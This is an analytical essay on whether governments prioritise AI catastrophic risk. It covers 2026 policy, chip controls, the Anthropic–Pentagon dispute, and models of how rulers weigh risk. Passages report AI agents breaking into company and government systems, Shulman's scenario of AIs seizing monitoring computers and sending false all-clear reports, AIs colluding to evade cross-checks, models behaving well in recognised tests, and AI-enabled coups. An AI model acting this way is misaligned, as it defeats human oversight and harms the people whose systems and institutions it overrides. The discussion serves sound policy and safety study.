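The same document lists AI capabilities that companies should watch for, including deceiving people, copying itself and helping to make biological weapons, but it sets no test for any of these. China's AI safety framework covers them in more detail, and its 2025 revision adds preventing loss of control as a principle, but companies don't have to follow the framework. China's officials have evidently thought about shared catastrophic risks from AI, but they have set pass marks for political risks and only given advice on most catastrophic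 ones.

The US government's action against Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is also hard to classify. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, barred its products from the Pentagon's supply chain under two laws. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon said people might die if Claude refused requests during an operation.

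The table puts this measure under "own authority" because the immediate harm was that a supplier could limit how officials used a tool they had bought. If the worry was about losing a battle, the measure belongs under rivalry. But a model that refuses orders would not remove anyone from office, so it is not a threat to incumbents in the sense used so far. The same is true of ideological bias, the subject of the 2025 order that requires agencies to buy only models that are truthful and politically neutral. Of the measures under "own authority", only the Chinese ones refer to anything that could bring down a government.

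### Rivalry with other states

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The Commerce Department said China could use them to build better weapons, plan military operations faster and monitor its citizens. On 16 November 2026 it tightened the controls again, to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt.

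Governments don't always put rivalry first either. Trump had put off tougher limits, and told reporters that nobody would want to insult China just before visiting. He also suggested that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once better ones exist. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had said he was frustrated by the Commerce Department's delays. A government that saw Chinese AI as an urgent danger to its survival would be unlikely to bargain over the controls like this.

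On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials. "Super intelligence" is the term his administration now uses for AI. Trump said the group would make sure that America "continues to lead the World", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It has no power to regulate companies.

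Yet the group's first decision was about shared harm. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group met on 15 October and asked the president's science advisers to assess three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of AI models. The last of these probably includes loss of control. The group has 120 days to complete its work, which gives it until about mid-February 2027. If the resulting report leads to binding rules, this row of the table will look misleading.

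### Shared catastrophic harm

Under the EU AI Act, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models have to test the models, protect them from theft, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to be in this group if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

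The EU's AI Act took several years to negotiate, and a late dispute over general-purpose models nearly blocked it. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for voluntary codes instead of binding duties, partly because they feared for young European companies such as Mistral in Paris. This matches Mancur Olson's argument that small groups with a lot at stake organize more effectively than large groups whose members each have little at stake. But the binding duties survived, even though no European government had reason to think that AI would remove it from power.

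California's law took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Unlike those two states, Illinois requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and California has since created a process for approving auditors.

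California's law addresses disasters that cause $1 billion or more in damage, but the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The EU could fine a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue up to $600 million. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stronger bill in 2024 that would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm, then signed the weaker version in 2025.

These laws are evidence against a strict version of the claim, since state legislators had little reason to fear that they would lose their seats because of AI. They fit the weaker version that the case histories supported, in which governments protect the public when the decision-makers have little to lose by doing so. The laws cost state treasuries almost nothing and apply to a handful of companies, most of them based in California. The strongest proposal failed after several of those companies opposed it.

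US federal policy on AI has relied mostly on voluntary measures. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for examining new models before release. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page accord with the White House. The companies promised internal controls against cyber, biological and chemical dangers, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a committee of directors to oversee the work. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the accord has no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to Crowell & Moring, the accord says only that turning these promises into law might make sense "over time".

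The accord now has deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and companies met on 3 December, and that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees are also supposed to meet by the January deadline. Outsiders will soon be able to check whether the companies have done what they promised, but it will take longer to find out whether the audits are good.

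The White House has also proposed overriding state AI laws. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists the proposal as *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), and it had not been enacted when the database collected it in July. If Congress adopted it without equivalent federal duties, the United States would have fewer binding protections against shared harm than it has now.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

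An uncontrolled AI system could harm both the United States and China, so each has a reason to want the other to be careful. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" throughout.

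Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the US and China would share methods for testing models before release. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he said both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

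At the summit, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump told the leaders that AI was almost entirely good but had some bad aspects that required great care. He then rejected any "globalist" regulation of it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. His administration had announced the new chip controls three days earlier.

The dialogue commits both leaders to very little, since neither has promised to give up a model, a chip or a weapon. It resembles the early Sanitary Conferences, where governments agreed that cholera was dangerous but not on who should bear the cost of stopping it. An incident channel could still be valuable, because if an AI system from one country attacked the other's power grid, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. That would protect both the public and the two governments, and a wish to protect either would be enough to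 explain the agreement.

### Budgets of public AI safety bodies

Several governments pay specialists to test AI models and study their dangers. Britain's AI Security Institute has the largest published budget, at £66 million a year. Congress gave the American equivalent up to $10 million for 2024, Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, and in late 2025 Australia announced A$29.9 million for a new one.

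These are small sums. The Secret Service costs roughly $3 billion a year, about 300 times what Congress allowed the American AI institute in 2024. Britain's institute would take almost two years to spend what the government spent on the Pindar bunker. But AI safety bodies mostly need researchers and computing time rather than armed guards or bunkers, so the difference in cost doesn't prove a difference in priorities.

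We can instead apply the test for neglect, Δp × L > C, to the British institute. A global catastrophe in Shulman and Thornley's sense would kill at least five of the world's roughly eight billion people. If Britain lost the same share of its 69 million people, about 43 million would die. At £2 million a life, close to the figure British transport planners use, the loss would be £86 trillion. The institute is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly risk of such a catastrophe by

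£66 million / £86 trillion ≈ 0.00008 percentage points,

or less than one in a million.

That threshold is low, and it doesn't count smaller disasters or the benefit to other countries. The institute probably meets it, and Britain could probably justify spending more. But the institute can only study dangers and report on them. Companies decide whether to act on its findings, and if they never did, the institute would fall short of the threshold whatever its budget.

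Some of the money in these budgets now goes to rivalry between countries, because two of the bodies have moved towards other concerns. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on crime and national security, not bias or free speech. A few months later the United States dropped "safety" from its institute's name and gave it the job of assessing foreign AI systems, starting with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

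British ministers funded the institute although there was no sign that AI threatened their hold on office. The first £100 million came in 2023, within months of ChatGPT making AI famous, and went to the taskforce that became the institute. The availability explanation therefore fits the institute's creation well. If that explanation is right, funding should also fall when public interest fades, but this has not been tested because interest in AI has only grown since.

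### The 2026 incidents as a test

In 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, broke into systems their developers had not meant them to enter. In July, many OpenAI agents gained access to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic also reported that its models had broken into other companies' systems. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had tried to get into American government websites. Veja mentions intrusions into several such sites and an Australian government portal, and says similar reports about other laboratories followed.

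If governments respond mainly to hazards that affect them directly, they should have reacted more strongly once agents got into government systems. The timing gives this idea some support. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the main official response in the United States was an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency. The accord came within days of OpenAI's September disclosure, and the Super Intelligence Force followed the next week.

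| What the agents reached | Official response | Force of the response |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies, from July | FTC investigation of several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices | Companies may have to hand over documents and give testimony |
| US government websites, disclosed in September | White House accord, then the Super Intelligence Force | Voluntary promises and a report |
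| An Australian government portal | Veja describes none | – |

The content of these responses does not support the idea that governments put threats to their own power ahead of shared risks. The White House's accord with AI companies asks them to stop their models from breaking into any technical system, and gives no special protection to the government's own systems. The accord is voluntary, whereas the FTC can compel companies to answer questions. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the announcement, Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump had dismissed the warnings about AI as a hoax.

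Any of several other events could have led the White House to call a meeting, even if no agent had accessed a government website. That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for companies to slow the development of new models, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX had backed him. Congressional elections were also five weeks away.

An AI agent that intrudes on a government website may embarrass officials or expose data, but it has almost no chance of removing them from power. These incidents are therefore weak evidence of what governments would do if AI threatened to displace them. They are more useful for judging whether officials treat an intrusion into government property as more serious than one into a private company, and in the United States there is little sign that they did.

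The administration acted much more forcefully against Anthropic in March. It used a national security law against a supplier whose model might refuse the government's instructions, and skipped steps the law normally requires. The Pentagon's deadline for ending its use of Anthropic's products was 30 September, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). On 29 September, the White House accepted Anthropic's voluntary promise to keep its models from breaking into other people's computers.

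This contrast suggests that senior American officials cared more about a model that disobeyed the Pentagon than about models that disobeyed their own developers. But the restrictions were also easier to impose, because they applied to one company and a government can refuse to buy a product without regulating an industry. Binding rules for all AI companies would have met more opposition and, in the administration's view, put the American lead in AI at risk.

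The incidents also came after years in which the federal government had done little about matters most experts agreed on. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found no concrete federal action on transparency, audits or legal protection for safety researchers. They attributed this to the government's trouble passing laws and coordinating its agencies. Limited capacity would explain the weak response to the intrusions just as well as indifference would.

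### What the public record cannot show

A government may describe a hazard in a document because the law it is using requires one. The Pentagon acted against Anthropic under two laws, one concerned with sabotage by an "adversary" and the other with manipulation by "any person", so it described a single dispute in two ways. In August 2026 a judge in California threw out the designation under the first law, ruling that the company posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against it (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*).

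In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Considering the same facts as the California court, the majority found that the decision resulted from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term, not from its public statements about AI safety. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had resolved the cases in which its model refused tasks. If the California judge is right about the motive, the measure protected officials from criticism as well as from an unreliable tool, and is closer to self-protection than its text suggests.

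Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

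The Chinese government's motives are harder to establish, since no court there is likely to question its reasons. Its draft rules on human-like AI services, published in December 2025, are consistent with concern for both users' welfare and its own power. The draft required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours and to have a person take over if a user threatened suicide. These duties look like consumer protection. But the draft also banned content that endangers national security, and a government that worries about what citizens say to each other may also worry about what millions of them hear from an AI companion.

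The table omits secret work, which published budgets would not show. Intelligence agencies presumably study how rivals use AI, and some may have plans for responding to an AI system that escapes control or helps somebody seize power. The table probably understates what governments do about rivalry and their own authority, because spies and soldiers do more of that work. It may also understate work on shared harm. For example, in December the White House said that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, but CNA's report gives only that conclusion, not the analysis behind it.

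## What this implies for AI governance priorities

A pandemic and a loss of control over AI would both harm everyone, but a government can survive a pandemic and probably couldn't survive if people lost control of AI systems. This difference could matter a great deal. Some writers find it encouraging, and their argument has three steps.

1. If people lost control of powerful AI systems, governments would lose power along with everyone else.
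2. Governments act early and forcefully against dangers that would remove them from power.
3. They will therefore act early and forcefully against loss of control.

In his 2023 interview with Patel, Carl Shulman says he expects the greatest danger when AI systems begin to do most AI research themselves and progress becomes very fast. If governments could avert a 10 percent risk of catastrophe by spreading that stage over one to three years instead of a few months, he thinks all of them would clearly gain, because only competition gives them a reason to hurry. But he doesn't assume they will slow down, since they might fail to notice a real risk or distrust each other too much.

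The conclusion also depends on conditions that the three steps leave out. Rulers must believe in the danger while they can still act on it, and each must expect to lose. The measures they take to save themselves must also protect everyone else.

### Sabotage as a safeguard

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect governments to restrain each other by threats. They argue that a state racing to build AI far better than people at nearly everything would endanger every other state, because it could either lose control of the system or use it to dominate them. Either outcome gives its rivals a reason to stop the project. They can spy on it, secretly sabotage the training of its models, openly attack its power supply or cooling, and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. A state that expects this has little reason to race. Hendrycks and colleagues call this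 standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading powers.

This kind of deterrence requires little concern for the public good. Even a government that doubted AI would ever escape control would sabotage a rival's project to avoid domination, and the public would be safer as a side effect. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the theory assumes states put their own survival and security first, and questions whether sabotage would keep working. Large state-backed projects will probably have strong security, and could use many AI systems to find and fix their own weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues think defence is harder. Insiders can always betray a project, and burying a data centre to protect it from missiles would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary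 one, giving rivals years to interfere.

Sabotage could also start a war, especially if a government mistakes a data centre that runs chatbots for one that is training a dangerous model. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend inspections, a shared understanding of which actions would provoke which response, and data centres built far from cities. Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk and to warn each other about incidents, which falls well short of inspections.

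### How strongly a ruler has to believe it

The ruler who chose between a disease programme (A) and a guard force (B) now has a third option at the same cost. Programme C pays for testing AI models and securing the data centres that run them, and it halves the yearly chance of losing control of AI. A programme raises the ruler's yearly chance of staying in office by Δp × r, where Δp is how much it reduces the yearly chance of a threat and r is the probability that the ruler would lose office if the threat occurred. For loss of control, r is 1, so C adds half of whatever the ruler believes the yearly chance to be. By the same formula, A added 0.2 percentage points, if a pandemic would remove the ruler with probability 0.2, and B added 2 percentage points.

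| Yearly chance of loss of control, in the ruler's opinion | What C adds to yearly survival in office | Order in which the ruler funds the programmes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | B, A, C |
| 0.1 percent | 0.05 points | B, A, C |
| 1.1 percent | 0.55 points | B, C, A |
| 4 percent | 2 points | B and C equally, then A |
| 10 percent | 5 points | C, B, A |

The 0.1 percent row is roughly Toby Ord's estimate of a 10 percent risk from AI over a century, spread evenly. The 1.1 percent row is based on Shulman, who told Patel that he put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five. He gave no period, so the row is calculated from a 20 percent risk over 20 years.

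Even if a catastrophe would certainly remove a ruler from power, the ruler may do little to prevent it. A ruler who accepted Ord's figure would fund AI safety last, after preparation for a pandemic that would probably leave them in office. A ruler who accepted Shulman's figure would still pay for the guards first. In a country with no risk of a coup, AI safety would come first once the ruler put the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe above 0.4 percent.

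The table may be too pessimistic because it counts only the loss of office. If loss of control would kill the ruler, and the ruler considers death ten times as bad as losing power, then at 1.1 percent, C is worth as much as 5.5 points of security in office. The risk may also be concentrated in the near future. If all of Ord's 10 percent fell within the next ten years, the risk would be about 1 percent a year.

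Timing could also reduce the effort, since a leader may expect to be gone before the danger arrives. At the rough rates used earlier, a democratic leader has a 25 percent chance of leaving office each year and an autocrat 10 percent. Their chances of still being in power in five years are

0.75<sup>5</sup> ≈ 24 percent and 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 59 percent.

An autocrat who cares only about staying in office therefore has more than twice as much reason to prepare for a danger five years away as an equally selfish elected leader. Elections make leaders answer for harm to the public, but they also shorten the period that a selfish leader plans for.

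Rivalry makes rulers less willing to be cautious. Suppose C slows the country's own AI work and so raises the yearly chance that a rival gains a decisive lead by 10 percentage points, and that such a lead would bring the ruler down half the time. C then adds 5 points to the ruler's yearly chance of losing power, so the ruler will adopt it only if they put the yearly chance of loss of control above 10 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race would accept risks this high. They note that during the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The 10 percent risk that the ruler in this example would accept is over 30,000 times higher.

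### Evidence that rivals could share

Shulman values experiments on AI systems' motives partly because they could change this calculation in two ways. If they produced strong evidence that AI systems would seize power given the chance, each government would worry more and would also see that the others had good reason to hold back. If the rival in the example also slows down, it no longer gains a lead, and the 5-point disadvantage of caution disappears.

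Researchers could give a model what looks like a chance to take over the process that scores its work, and see whether it does. They could also build a lie detector that reads a model's internal workings, then train the model to fool the detector and check whether it still catches lies. But a model that meant to seize power later would have a strong reason to behave well in any test it recognised, and researchers can't safely give it a real opportunity. The evidence might therefore stay ambiguous even if the danger were great.

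When evidence about the dangers of AI is ambiguous, politicians can choose the experts who suit them. Shulman expected that officials who cared mainly about outpacing other countries would prefer Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who dismisses the danger, to Geoffrey Hinton, who takes it seriously. President Trump has since called warnings about AI a hoax. Shulman compares the situation to climate change, where decades of research produced a firm consensus and considerable action, though less than he thinks the problem deserves. Many American politicians still deny or ignore climate change.

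Governments might also relax too soon. Shulman's remark that people round a risk of 1 percent or 0.1 percent down to zero concerns a late stage, after safeguards have stopped models from misbehaving in most tests. The public would still have a lot to lose. A 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills five billion people amounts to 50 million expected deaths. If each new generation of models carried a separate 1 percent risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 generations would be

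1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 39 percent.

Shulman thinks an agreement that weakens in this way would still be worth having, because it would give governments time to set up inspections and respond when another side cheats.

### Leaders who bargain separately

An AI system that had escaped control could deal with governments one at a time, whereas the hopeful argument depends on their being a group with one interest. Shulman suggests the system might offer advanced technology to a country that was behind in the AI race, in return for data centres or workers to build robots. It might threaten to assassinate a leader who refused. He compares this with the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Most of the soldiers who overthrew the Aztecs were local people with grievances against them, and the Spanish later subjugated these allies too.

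Patel doubted that any government would be foolish enough to accept an AI's offer. Shulman replied that each leader would worry about somebody else accepting first, and that an AI could argue and negotiate better than any human politician. A leader might reasonably think they had a 5 percent chance of keeping power as the AI's enemy and a 30 percent chance as its friend, so self-interest would favour surrender. German conservatives made a similar misjudgement about Hitler in 1933.

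These bargains become possible only after an AI has escaped and gained something to offer or threaten with. They are a reason to expect that resistance will collapse at the end, but they don't weaken a ruler's motive to prevent the escape. Governments could therefore gain a great deal by acting before any AI has the leverage to negotiate.

### Losing control without an attack

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a kind of loss of control that, unlike a coup or an assassination, has no specific date. Other writers call it gradual disempowerment. In this scenario, companies and armies that let AI make decisions outcompete those that don't, and people lose the skills to take the work back. Eventually AI runs so much of the economy that switching it off would be as disruptive as shutting down the power grid. This happens through decisions that each save time or money, without any attack on the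 government.

Secret police look for conspirators, so they would find nothing to report. Rulers might welcome each step, since AI systems don't go on strike or join plots. Shulman describes a more hostile version in which AI systems take over the computers meant to monitor them and keep sending reports that nothing is wrong, so the decisive moment would pass before any official knew about it.

Rulers have some experience of guarding against slow losses of authority. Those who feared their generals set up rival forces to watch each other, and a suspicious president could similarly buy AI from several companies and use each system to check the others. Shulman doubts this would be enough. If the systems shared the goal of taking over and could communicate secretly, they could act together, as rival guard units might if they discovered a shared grievance. Keeping people in charge of particular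 decisions is simpler, and Trump and Xi's agreement on human involvement in military decisions is a start. But an army that falls behind because its officers decide too slowly will be under pressure to abandon such a rule.

### Would a serious accident change anything?

In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued against relying on a "warning shot", a recoverable AI accident that frightens governments into acting. Early in 2021 he had advised colleagues to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI. He reasoned that if governments wouldn't ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous after COVID-19 had killed millions of people, they wouldn't agree to restrain AI. Only a handful of researchers had much to gain from those experiments, and governments themselves funded many of them, whereas AI companies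 have enormous commercial interests behind them and the danger of AI is harder to explain. By October 2022 he thought campaigners had achieved almost nothing.

His essay drew many replies on LessWrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, observed that COVID-19 is only one case, and that a government can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one. Another commenter gave the example of nuclear weapons, which few countries have built although many had strong reasons to want them. Others replied that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading and could put pressure on smaller states. One cited Anders Sandberg's finding that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them, which implies that AI should be very hard to ban.

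Soares's main example is government inaction on gain-of-function research, which few leaders expected to lose office over. It shows how governments treat a hazard that is unlikely to remove them from power, but not how they would treat one that certainly would. The attacks of 11 September 2001 are a closer comparison, because they made American leaders feel that the state itself was under attack. The government acted within weeks, but much of its spending went to measures that added little safety. After a serious AI accident, inaction may therefore be less likely than a fast and expensive response to the wrong problem.

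Events since 2022 support both sides. In *Caring, the problem within*, an essay for a group that campaigns against dangerous virus research, Wain-Hobson credits Trump's 2025 order with breaking a 13-year deadlock, but adds that Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia haven't followed. Campaigners eventually got some of what they wanted, but 13 years is a very long time given how quickly AI develops.

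Several people who replied to Soares placed more hope in companies than in governments. The AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah both said that a warning would be useful mainly for changing what AI developers do. The response to the 2026 intrusions fits this view fairly well. An AI company's chief executive made the most prominent call for a slowdown, while the White House asked for voluntary promises.

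Eli Lifland, another forecaster, tried to put numbers on the whole sequence, assuming that AI would otherwise end in catastrophe. He gave a 75 percent chance that a warning occurs, 50 percent that people worried about AI have a good plan ready, 35 percent that they have enough influence to carry it out, and 5 percent that the plan then prevents the catastrophe. Together these give

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.35 × 0.05 ≈ 0.7 percent.

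The figures are guesses, but they show why getting a warning may matter less than what happens after it. Even if a warning were certain, the total would stay below 1 percent. If the plan had a 20 percent chance of success, the total would rise to 2.6 percent.

### Rulers who want AI for themselves

Rulers could also be AI's most dangerous users. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power by using AI in place of the many helpers a coup used to need. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in a 2025 paper, which Davidson discusses in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview by Daniel Filan that year.

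Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar start from the fact that anyone seizing power today needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. In Leipzig in 1989, for example, the security forces didn't fire on protesters. Developers could build military robots and administrative systems that always obey a single leader. Somebody could also train a hidden loyalty into a system before an army adopts it, or keep sole use of AI that outperforms any human at hacking or military planning. The plotters could be officers or company executives, but the person best placed to do this may be a head of government who already commands the army and wants to avoid the next election.

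Selectorate theory suggests that rulers might spend a smaller share of their budgets on public goods if AI lets them rely on fewer supporters. In the version described earlier, a ruler with W supporters spends a share W / (W + p) of the budget on public goods, where p is the price of those goods. If p is 100, a ruler who needs 1,000 supporters spends 91 percent on public goods. If AI can replace 900 of those supporters, the share falls to 50 percent. The statistical evidence for the theory is weak, but it is plausible that rulers provide schools and clean water partly because they need many people's help.

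Rulers' attention to AI risk therefore doesn't protect against an AI-enabled coup, and may make one easier. A government that took loss of control seriously might move the most advanced AI work into one secret project, limit access to a few trusted officials, and insist on models that always follow orders. Each measure has a legitimate security purpose, but together they would give a small group exclusive control of obedient and very powerful AI, with no outsiders who could object. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose such a project on different grounds, arguing that China would see it as a bid for dominance and try to stop it.

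The two dangers can also make each other worse. A comment on the LessWrong page *AI-enabled coups*, which is about the paper, argues that people who seized power with AI would have to trust it completely because they would have few human helpers to supervise it. If the AI had aims of its own, it could then take power from them.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, that auditors check models for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the most powerful systems. Governments may dislike the first recommendation, because a model that can refuse an unlawful order may also refuse a lawful one. The Pentagon has already cut off a supplier partly because its model might refuse instructions.

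Self-interest may still help prevent an AI-enabled coup by a president, because legislators, judges, governors and opposition leaders would all lose power in one. They have as strong a motive to prevent it as rulers have to prevent an ordinary coup, and in a democracy they have some authority to act. In a country where the leader already controls the legislature and courts, almost nobody in office has both the motive and the authority.

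### The case for resilience

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments should invest in resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm from any source, before restricting AI. To keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, a government has to control a single chokepoint, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect publicly available models to match the leading ones within months. A resilient society has defences in many places, and these also work against attackers who don't use AI.

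Kapoor and Narayanan take cybersecurity as their model. Programs that find software flaws faster than any unaided person have been freely available for years. Attackers can use them, but defenders can too, and now do so routinely. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such changes weren't painless, and that attackers briefly had the advantage when malicious programs first spread across the internet. They want similar help for hospitals, schools and power grids, which have few security staff. Against biological attacks, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and paying trusted experts to look for gaps in these controls. An attacker who gets good advice from an AI still needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

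Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers can have the advantage, because a new pathogen can spread faster than scientists can develop a treatment, and old software in power stations and waterworks can go unpatched for years. They therefore want governments to track AI chips as they track enriched uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that many systems are poorly defended, and they consider export controls on chips a modest measure, so the two groups differ mainly about how much time restrictions can provide. If it is a few months, governments should put most of their effort into defences. If it is several years, restrictions are considerably more useful, though mainly because they allow time to build defences.

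Resilience offers less protection against loss of control. Better security for power grids and laboratories would hinder an AI system as it would a terrorist, but it wouldn't stop people from gradually handing over authority to AI systems.

Kapoor and Narayanan explain why governments neglect resilience without assuming that rulers are selfish. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and the American system lets too many people block or delay each of these. A president can restrict an AI company without anyone else's agreement, so restrictions look attractive even if they achieve less. DNA screening is a small test of this explanation, because presidents can require it of federally funded scientists without Congress. The Biden administration did so in 2024. In May 2025 the Trump administration told officials to rewrite the rules within 90 days. As Kapoor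 and Narayanan would expect, a president acted on resilience when no one else had to agree, but the next president can change a measure adopted this way.

Weak policymaking explains Washington better than Wuhan, where officials could have reported an outbreak and chose not to. If weak policymaking is the cause, advocates should push for ordinary laws and help agencies work together. But if leaders are acting out of self-interest, better agencies will still serve whatever those leaders want, so advocates should concentrate on elections and independent oversight.

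### The costs of calling AI a security threat

Advocates who want quick action can tell governments that AI endangers their own security. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend viewing AI through a national security lens, and the history of counterterrorism shows how much money this framing can release. Security cooperation can also protect the public. One reply to Soares cites the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States began paying in 1991 to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union.

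Officials who hear that AI is a security threat may conclude that they have to build it first. One reply to Soares warns that the American government might accept the risk of a catastrophe to stay ahead of China. This kind of message makes rulers less likely to choose caution, because it raises the perceived disadvantage of caution more than the perceived chance of loss of control.

A security threat also gives the executive a reason to bypass normal procedures. Kapoor and Narayanan call government action extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm occurs, burdens companies that aren't directly responsible, or avoids democratic approval. They point out that such powers tend to grow. In the 1990s the US government treated encryption software as a weapon for export purposes and investigated a programmer for releasing it. Courts and later officials reversed the restrictions,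 and encryption now protects online shopping and banking. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information on the internet.

Security agencies also choose which version of a problem to solve, as American officials did when they stocked anthrax vaccine rather than masks. If officials treat AI-assisted pandemics as terrorism, they will probably fund vaccines against pathogens that terrorists might use, and spend less on cleaning indoor air or detecting unknown diseases. Secrecy would make it harder to share evidence about loss of control with rivals, who need to see it if they are to slow down together.

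Advocates can avoid some of these problems by choosing their words carefully. Warning that China might be the first to build dangerous AI supports the case for racing. The risk that AI could escape its developers' control applies equally to American and Chinese laboratories, so warning about it gives both governments the same reason for caution.

### Where extra effort would count most

Work on any of these dangers is worth more if governments wouldn't do it anyway.

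| Priority | Would rulers do it without pressure? | What others can add | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defences against AI-assisted pandemics | Partly, and mostly against terrorists | DNA screening, early detection, protective equipment | Whether defences can keep up with attackers |
| Evidence on loss of control | Partly, through public institutes | Experiments that rival governments both trust | Deceptive models may pass the tests |
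| Checks on leaders' own use of AI | Rarely | Audits, shared access, laws on refusing unlawful orders | Leaders can block many of them |
| Presenting AI as a security threat | Yes | Little, as officials already do it | Racing, secrecy and concentrated power |

AI-assisted pandemics are likely to stay neglected because AI makes a pandemic more likely without making each one much more likely to remove a ruler from power. Suppose AI doubled the yearly chance of a severe pandemic from 1 to 2 percent. A prime minister with a 20 percent chance of being removed if one occurred would face an extra 0.2 percentage points of yearly risk, and an autocrat with a 5 percent chance would face an extra 0.05 points. Neither would have much reason to change the budget.

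It doesn't follow that funders should leave loss of control to governments. Ord put the risk from AI over the next century at 10 percent and the risk from engineered pandemics at 3 percent. Suppose that governments will eventually do 60 percent of the useful work on AI risk and only 20 percent of the useful work on pandemics. The risk left for others to reduce is then

10 × 0.4 = 4 points from AI and 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 points from pandemics.

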